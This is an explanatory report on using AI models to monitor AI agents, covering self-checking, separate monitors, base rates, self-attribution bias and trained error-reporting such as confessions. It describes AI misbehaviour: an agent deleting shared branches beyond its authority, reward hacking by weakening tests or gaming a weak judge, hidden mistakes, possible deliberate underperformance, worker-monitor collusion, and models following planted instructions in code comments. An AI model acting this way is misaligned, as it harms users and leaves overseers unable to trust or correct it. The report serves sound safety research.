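# AI monitors for AI agents: self-checking, separate checkers and their incentives

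## What does it mean for an AI to monitor itself or another AI?

AI monitoring means using an AI model to check what an AI agent does. An agent here is a model that carries out a task largely by itself, running commands, editing files or sending messages. The checker may be the model that did the work or a second one. Developers use AI monitoring because agents make harmful mistakes and people cannot review everything agents do.

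*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of its coding agent, describes one such mistake. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code; some exist only on a programmer's own machine, others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Unless something stops such a command before it runs, other people may lose their work.

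Claude Code asks the user to approve actions by default, but users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. There are also many actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have stopped to wait for a human decision. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also ran a monitoring system over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents in five months, which is too many for any team of people to review.

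In this report, the principal is the person or organisation that the agent works for and whose interests the checking should serve. In the example of the untidy branches, the principal is the user. The worker is the AI agent whose outputs or actions need checking, and the monitor is the AI process that checks them. Research papers also call the worker a solver, generator or policy, and the monitor an auditor, verifier, reviewer or critic.

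Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges how far an action reaches and takes a shared resource for a private one. The branch deletion could be either. A monitor has to work out what the user authorised to catch overeager behaviour, but to catch an honest mistake it may need a fact about the system that the worker also lacked.

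### Who checks, when, and for what reward

Whoever sets up a monitor has to decide which model does the checking, when it checks, and what its training rewards. These decisions are largely independent. A description such as "a second AI reviews the work" partly specifies the model, but not when it checks or what its training rewards.

The simplest arrangement is for the worker to check its own work in the same conversation. A developer can also give the work to the same model in a new conversation, or to a different model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new conversation matters by presenting the same action either in the model's own earlier turn or in a new conversation as material from the user. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn. Explicitly telling a model that it had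 written the action had very little effect.

In self-monitoring, the same model does the work and judges it. A separate monitor runs as its own process, with its own instructions and its own view of the work, but it may use the same underlying model. The terms overlap, since a fresh copy of the model that did the work, given its own instructions, fits both definitions.

A monitor with its own view of the work can see less than the worker does. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the worker's commands, but not the worker's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic designed it this way partly so that the worker could not talk the monitor into a bad decision with a line such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". As a result, the monitor sometimes lacks context. If a worker cancels a job that the user never named, the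 monitor cannot tell whether the worker looked up the job's number or made it up.

How much a correct objection helps depends on when the monitor raises it. An approval gate is a monitor that allows or blocks an action before it runs, and only a gate could have prevented the branches from being deleted. A monitor can instead examine a finished output, as when OpenAI has a model review every set of code changes that its engineers propose. This works for a bug in the code, which does no harm until someone merges it, but it would not save a branch that the agent deleted while producing the output. A monitor can also review stored records after the fact. It can then examine the whole run without time pressure, but it can only report damage, or help someone repair it and prevent the next case.

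In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model. Over many attempts, this pushes the model towards what *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls "outputs that a grader scores highly", which may not be the outputs the principal would want. For example, a worker that earns reward whenever its code passes the tests can also earn it by weakening the tests. Earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

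Here, an incentive is whatever the training signal makes more likely, whether or not the model wants reward or thinks about it. Researchers disagree about whether models do. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens the parts that recognise trash and put it away, without making the model value reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* hypothesises that training on outcomes tends to produce models that track the grader, because doing so increases reward under almost any scoring rule. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival views all describe a model whose behaviour does well in training. Under any of these views, if a monitor gets more reward for letting errors through than for flagging them, training will tend to produce a monitor that lets errors through.

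A developer can reward a monitor for the success of the task it checks, which gives it the same incentive as the worker, or for the accuracy of its checking, which gives it a separate incentive. The developer can also give the monitor no special training. Claude Code's monitor is Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 with fixed written instructions, and OpenAI's reviewer is also a general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the roles apart because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This argument about incentives is a good one, but instructions change what a model is asked to do, not what its earlier training rewarded, so making a monitor separate does not by itself give it separate incentives.

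### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or wrong items that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable items that it flags or blocks. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because one that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

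In an invented example, a worker performs 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

The monitor stops 16 harmful actions, misses 4 and raises about 100 false alarms, so about one in seven of its roughly 116 alarms is real. Most are false despite the 1% false-alarm rate because acceptable actions outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1.

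The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses for the same purpose, is

share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all items that are harmful), c the share of harmful items that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. In the example b is 0.002, c is 0.8 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.14. Raise the base rate tenfold, to 200 harmful actions in 10,000, and the very same monitor is right in about 62% of its alarms.

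A detector's accuracy on a test set can be badly misleading, because failures may be far more common there than in any real deployment. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on detectors whose alarms were correct 97% to 99% of the time, but on a set of runs of which 87% had failed. For one detector that caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, the paper calculates that only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

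How much a hundred false alarms matter depends on what happens to them. If a person reviews the flagged records afterwards, they read 116 records instead of 10,000 and find 16 of the 20 problems. If each alarm interrupts someone's work, alarm fatigue may return. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors flagged safe runs, and it warns that repeated false alarms can wear down users' trust and make them less willing to respond. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor then misses more problems. OpenAI deliberately accepted more misses in its code reviewer because it believed people would bypass a reviewer that raised too many false alarms.

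In the example, a monitor that never flagged anything would give the right verdict on 9,980 of the 10,000 actions, or 99.8%, while the monitor in the table is right on about 9,896, or 99%. A developer who trained monitors by rewarding plain accuracy on these actions would therefore give the higher reward to the one that flags nothing. "Rewarded for accurate checking" has to mean weighting misses and false alarms by how much they harm the principal, not just counting correct verdicts.

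### The precedent in banking

Organisations had this problem with people long before they had it with software. Separation of duties is the rule that no single person should control every step of a sensitive process. Its best-known form in banking is maker-checker, in which one employee creates a payment and a second must approve it before any money moves.

Bank supervisors came to insist on such rules after banks lost large sums. The Basle Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft from the international body of banking supervisors, named inadequate separation of duties as one of the major causes that supervisors typically find behind large losses from poor controls. In its example, a person who runs both the front office of a trading operation, which makes the trades, and the back office, which processes and records them, can lose money and then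 alter the figures to hide it. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) keeps the rule and gives much the same reason, that conflicting duties may lead people to hide losses and errors.

The second person has two rather different jobs, both listed in *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a note for business customers of the bank Citi. The checker catches slips, such as a wrong digit in an account number. They also deter fraud by the maker and give someone a chance to discover it early.

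To catch a slip, the checker has to judge the payment differently from the maker. The checker comes to it fresh and probably won't misread the same digit. But if both employees rely on the same faulty invoice, both sign and the payment goes out. This is a shared error, a mistake that both maker and checker make, so neither objects.

To deter fraud, the checker must have nothing to gain from the maker's scheme. The Basle Committee applied this to pay, advising that the board or the highest levels of management should set internal auditors' compensation, rather than the managers whose work they examine. Separating the two roles doesn't protect against fraud if the maker and checker agree to split the money. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, a page on a US security standard, includes this limit in its description, which states that separation of duties helps to reduce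 the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

Software engineers have adopted the rule for AI. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a maker and a separate checker on the principle that "the one who produces should not be the one who approves". In a bank, a second employee usually brings both differences, having a different education, different habits and a career of their own to protect. A second AI process may bring neither. Two copies of one model have learnt exactly the same things, and even models from different companies may make the same mistakes. A model also has no salary or career, and the closest thing it has to an interest is the incentive that training gave it. If the same reward shaped worker and monitor, an error that earns reward for one may earn it for the other. They can then collude, meaning that they act together against the principal's interest,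 without any agreement, because training can teach both the same behaviour. Developers therefore have to build in both differences deliberately, and both are smallest when a model checks itself.

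## Can a model catch its own errors?

A model that checks its own work uses the same training for both tasks, but it can still catch some of its errors because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires reading each row, column and box. A model that has put two sevens in one row can find the mistake by rereading the grid, without any new knowledge.

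Other errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which remain when it checks its work. A model that has learnt the wrong date for a treaty will probably approve that date when it checks. If the worker that deleted the old branches believed they were the user's own, asking it whether the command was safe would not have corrected that belief.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each model judged its own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. To measure how much the checking helped, they used

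verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers it accepts on checking are correct. The gain is 15 points, roughly what a developer would get by asking for new answers until the checker accepted one. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than for questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. But models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the tasks.

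### Self-correction since 2023

Researchers first studied self-checking as self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Early papers reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that two of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. Without that help, GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. A survey the next year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when a model gets reliable outside feedback or has had large-scale training in self-correction.

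Perhaps the models knew enough to correct themselves and simply didn't do it. To find out, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the model's own half-finished answer or in the user's message, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

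The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and hardly ever show anyone correcting a mistake. Models trained on long reasoning, which is full of such corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot.

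This comparison probably overstates the problem for a monitor, because nobody had asked the model to check its half-finished answer, while a mistake in a user's message invites a reply. The errors were also planted. Tsui then took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so they knew enough to catch that share. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge, in which case presenting the errors differently would not help.

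*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the value of a second look depends heavily on the task. It tested five models on tasks including SAT, a type of logic problem in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. On these problems, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. The models changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

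The same model did much worse on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. It changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In this benchmark, gains tended to be larger on the kinds of question whose answers a model could check against explicit criteria.

Some of what researchers have measured as self-correction may be an effect of how tests are graded. The grading program marks a question wrong if it can't find a final answer in the model's text, so a model that runs out of space on its first attempt and prints its answer on the second will seem to have corrected itself. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these formatting effects from real changes of answer. In models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, real changes had close to no net effect on accuracy. In five tests of two much larger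 models, the net effect was exactly zero, even though measured accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. The smallest models did change their answers, often for the worse.

Formatting can also make self-correction look harmful. When Chen and colleagues used prompts that tended to cut the second answer short, an apparent gain became an apparent loss. The grading software may therefore have contributed to both the early pessimism and some of the later optimism. It seems unlikely to explain all the gains that Stav and colleagues found, since there is no obvious reason for formatting problems to be worst on the questions that are easiest to check.

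Stronger models may also have less to gain because they already check as they go. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% in two older families. The newer models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, likewise found that reasoning models improved little with further self-correction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports another explanation from a study by Li, which found that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because the errors they still make are deeper.

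### Self-attribution bias

A monitor has to tell good work from bad, but it doesn't have to correct anything. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards actions in their own earlier turns, which makes this judgement harder. They call this leniency self-attribution bias.

The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and used three ways of asking for a rating. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a new conversation, presented by the user. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

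The main tasks were these:

- **Code correctness.** Models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real bug reports and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software projects' own tests settled which patches worked.
- **Code risk.** The researchers added comments to the code that posed as notes from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the patch.
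- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, many of them involving scam emails. In a separate simulation they handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The results for code correctness use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, counting a tie as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for an alarm.

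The monitor's AUROC was 0.99 when it saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one passing and one failing patch, it therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new conversation, and 8% to 11% of the time when the patch was part of its own conversation. The AUROC fell because the monitor's bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. An equal rise would have left the AUROC unchanged.

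The effect on decisions could be even larger. In one of the code-risk settings, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the patch appeared as its own action. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

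Telling a model outright that it wrote the work typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so the rating depended on where the work appeared in the conversation. Tsui found something similar inside two small models. He measured how their internal activity differed between errors in the model's answer and errors in the user's message. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for errors in the user's message made the models correct their own errors more often, even though the text had not changed.

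Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. It did in some cases, and they suggest this may be because a long stretch of reasoning makes the interaction less like a model judging what it has just done.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, such as patches that another model wrote, because they can reuse the set and compare results. On such patches, the previous-turn and same-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99, as good as the baseline. A developer who relied on that test would expect the same performance in use, but the AUROC would fall to 0.89 or 0.92 once the monitor began judging its own work. Any alarm threshold chosen on the fixed set would also be wrong. The prepared computer-use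 situations were an exception, showing some bias even though the models had not produced the actions.

The tasks were short and simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Khullar and colleagues did not study long runs in which an agent takes many steps, so the size of the bias there is unknown. The experiments establish that a self-monitor can judge its own work too leniently without any plan to deceive.

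### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours text that resembles its own. Experiments on self-attribution keep the text the same and change where it appears, while experiments on self-preference compare different texts. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing. They also cite work that traces self-preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable. Moving the text to a new conversation can't remove that familiarity, since the words are still the same.

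A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. The danger for monitoring is that a model also accepts wrong answers because they resemble the ones it would have given. Lu and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing solutions from 12 models. The more closely the worker's solutions resembled the monitor's, the more wrong answers the monitor accepted. Models that were better at solving problems also missed a larger share of their own errors. Reasoning training increased that share further in both model families where the researchers could compare versions from before and after the training.

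Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, review its own solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. It flagged 85% of its wrong answers but also 35% of its correct ones, which is too harsh if anything. The model raised 59 objections, but revising its work in response corrected only nine answers and made three correct ones wrong. The damage would have been greater if the model had not ignored most of its false alarms.

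In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a small test on 25 tasks in which two coding models estimated how likely various patches were to succeed. Both gave higher estimates to patches from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex than to those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT also solved more of the tasks in the main experiment, so its higher estimates for its own patches may reflect a real difference in ability rather than self-preference.

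So a model is not necessarily lenient toward its own style. The study by Lu and colleagues covers far more models and tasks than the other two, and its average result is a good reason for suspicion. A developer still has to measure the particular model's miss rate and false-alarm rate on its own work.

### Checking in a fresh context

A developer can avoid self-attribution bias fairly easily by asking about the action in a new conversation. This takes a little more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, where the system can reuse its earlier processing.

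It is less certain how much a new conversation helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). Song scored each review by its F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, and a second review in that same session scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh session and the single review was not statistically significant. The paper's first version had claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session there as well, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified.

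This experiment used planted errors, and self-attribution bias is usually weaker on work the model did not produce. A fresh session might therefore help more with a model's own errors than these figures suggest. But even in the best setup, the model found fewer than 30% of the errors, so the old conversation can't have been the main obstacle.

Experiments by Kaddour and colleagues show more directly how much of the problem remains when a model checks work in a fresh context. They gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then read the task and the proposed patch, explored the code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could read files but not run the tests.

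| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The reviewers greatly overestimated success and could barely tell working patches from broken ones. Khullar and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, and differences in the tasks probably account for much of the gap. The tasks here required changes averaging 107 lines across about four files, and a patch of that size can look sensible while failing for a reason that only a reviewer who knows the codebase well would see. A high self-monitoring score on one set of problems seems to be a poor predictor of the score on another.

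Seeing the finished patch may even have misled the reviewers. For all three models, agents that saw only the task before anyone had attempted it predicted success slightly better than the reviewers did, although none of the differences was significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failing patches to which it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For one failing patch, the ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line fix and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave out the missing field, and estimated 25%. This kind of review cost about twice as much.

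Part of the improvement came only from the models lowering their estimates in general. GPT-5.2-Codex cut its estimates by almost the same amount for working and broken patches, so it became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the broken patches, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Models may judge work better by comparing alternatives than by rating one piece by itself. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models generate several solutions to programming and mathematics problems and then choose among them. Comparing the solutions in pairs raised the success rate by up to 10% over scoring each one separately. When a model scores a solution without comparing it to others, it often gives a high score to a wrong one that looks plausible. The method needs several attempts, at least one of them correct,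 so it suits a finished piece of code better than a single command awaiting approval.

A self-monitor also does better when it can see the results of its work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studied eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted they would complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts during the task, and their judgements afterwards were more accurate than their forecasts had been. The programming tasks showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the embodied agents could observe the results of their actions while the code reviewers could not run the tests. The models were still overconfident. Their confidence rose along with their accuracy, and after the task it still differed from how often they were right by an average of 9% to 35%, depending on the model.

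Checking work in a new conversation thus removes one source of leniency, and outside evidence can fill some gaps in the model's knowledge. But if training has rewarded the model for presenting its work as finished and correct, it may still do so in the new conversation, unless the developer also rewards it for reporting its errors honestly.

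## Can a model be rewarded separately for reporting its own errors?

*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data. Ordinary training can encourage this, because a model graded only on its finished work may lose reward for pointing out a fault that the grader would otherwise have missed.

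A developer can ask the model for two outputs, the work and a report on the work, and reward the report only for its accuracy. A model that fails at the task can still earn the full reward for its report by admitting the failure. This gives the model an incentive to report accurately that is separate from its incentive to do the task well.

Two companies published systems of this kind around the end of 2025. OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to write what it calls confessions, and DeepSeek trained a model for mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2, to grade its own proofs.

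### OpenAI's confessions

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a second message asks the model to report on the answer it has just given. The report lists what a good answer should have done, analyses whether the answer did it, and then lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and judgement calls. A judge model scores the report for honesty, and this score doesn't change the reward for the answer. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

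Barak and colleagues argue that even if a model can fool a judge about its answer, it may not be as easy to fool the judge about its confession. They use the example of a hard programming problem where the model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of hacking the grader successfully. If success earns one point, an honest attempt earns 0.1 points on average and hacking earns 0.5, so training favours hacking.

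Once the model has hacked, its options for the confession are different. It can deny the hack, and perhaps the judge will believe the denial half the time. It can also admit the hack and show how it was done, which is much easier than solving the original problem. The admission earns more on average as long as the judge verifies it more than half the time. More generally, honesty earns more reward when

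share of true admissions the judge accepts > share of false denials the judge accepts

The argument depends on letting the model keep its reward for the hack. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true admissions (an invented figure) and 50% of false denials. A model that hacks and admits it earns an average of 0.5 for the task and 0.9 for the confession, or 1.4 in total. A model that hacks and denies it earns an average of 0.5 for each, or 1.0 in total. If admitting the hack cancelled the task reward, the model that admitted it would earn only 0.9, less than the model that denied it. The drawback of letting the model keep the reward is that confession training doesn't directly discourage hacking, because the hack still earns the same reward.

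To test the idea, Barak and colleagues chose a task that their judge graded poorly. They asked the model for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and used the same weak judge for the answers and the confessions. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. One request was for a letter from a chef about trying a new sport, in sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. In the published translation, the first sentence is labeled "(12)" but has 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that this sentence didn't seem to have 12 words and marked the instruction as not followed.

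As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers with wrong word counts. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of these failures. The researchers attribute this to how easily the judge could check a failure once the model had pointed it out. The confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instruction, so it was not simply confessing to everything.

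It is less clear how much of the improvement came from rewarding the confessions. A model might readily report a wrong word count when asked, and it might get better at counting for other reasons. A second run on the same task without the reward for confessing would help separate these effects.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests unlike the training tasks. Each test checked for one kind of bad behaviour, and another model sorted the confessions by what they admitted. When the bad behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to report a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the behaviour had not occurred, and even the untrained model usually said so or didn't mention it.

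For a monitor, that means a lower miss rate with little change in false alarms. The model may have become more honest, or it may have checked its answers more thoroughly, which would produce the same result. On one test the trained model seemed to get worse. The test included a warning that the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%, which might lead it to answer badly on purpose. In most of the confessions that failed this test, the model admitted to wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it gave them to avoid scoring above 50%.

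A developer can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions, either alongside the chain of thought or in place of it. The confessions helped on some tests, but on many the monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought. The comparison was preliminary, and some of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not really wrongdoing. Confessions may be more useful if future models write reasoning that is harder to read, or none at all. They are also easy to add to ordinary training, because the judge does not need to know the correct answer to the task.

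The model confesses in the same conversation in which it did the work, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions too leniently in that setting. Barak and colleagues suggest the shared conversation could be an advantage, because the model can still draw on the internal processing behind its answer, including any reasoning it didn't write down. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

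### DeepSeekMath-V2's self-graded proofs

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a word count, because it may reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore had to build a judge for proofs before they could reward a model for judging its own.

They began with a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs for training, and the verifier earned

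1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

Under this formula, the reward does not depend on which faults the verifier describes. A verifier could misread a flawed proof, object to a step that was fine, and still earn the full reward by giving the right low score. Anyone who relied on that objection to repair the proof would be working on the wrong step.

Shao and colleagues fixed this by adding a meta-verifier, which read the verifier's analysis and checked whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They trained it on analyses graded by experts. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's quality score, which also ran from 0 to 1, so a correct score with invented faults earned little or nothing.

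After this change, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for raising those ratings, so ratings from the mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

The last component was the generator, which writes the proofs. Without special training it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore asked it to follow each proof with an analysis and a grade, and rewarded it by the formula

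R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade × quality of analysis)

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification scores the quality of the analysis. The accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus the gap between the generator's grade and the verifier's score. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets the top quality score. An analysis that supports a wrong grade would probably score lower, so the figures for wrong grades are upper limits.

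| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (worthless) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1 | 1 |

For any given proof, the generator earns the most by grading it accurately. But a better proof with an inflated grade can still earn more (0.50) than a worthless proof with an accurate grade (0.24). The generator does best by finding and fixing the faults in its proof before it finishes, which is what Shao and colleagues wanted it to learn.

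The choice of weights matters most on problems where the generator can't tell whether its proof is right. Take a problem on which a serious attempt has a 30% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. The generator's best guess is to grade the attempt 0, which will be right 70% of the time. With a sound analysis, the attempt earns on average

0.76 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.396

The generator would earn 0.24 for writing nonsense and admitting it, which is less than it would earn for a serious attempt. If the two weights were swapped, the admitted nonsense would earn 0.76 and the serious attempt 0.604, so training would teach the model to give up on hard problems and admit it. A developer who adds the two rewards together therefore has to give the work more weight than the report. OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping the reward for the confession out of the reward for the answer.

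The formula also gives the generator little reason to show doubt in its grade. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. A grade of 1 has an expected accuracy of 0.6, while the cautious grade of 0.5 has an expected accuracy of 0.5, so the generator gets a higher expected reward for calling the proof perfect. Its written analysis can still mention the doubtful step, but a principal who reads only the grade will miss it.

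DeepSeekMath-V2 and OpenAI's model each use one set of parameters for both the work and the report, so training a model to report honestly could also change how well it does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to prevent this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The developer switches the adapter off while the model works, so training the adapter can't affect the work. Later training of the main model could still change the reports, because the reporter also depends on the main model's parameters.

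### Competition results since 2025

In the setup that used the most computation of those Shao and colleagues tried, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Expert graders found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

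Other systems have since matched or passed these results. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a single model to write, check, repair and rank proofs. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the IMO (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

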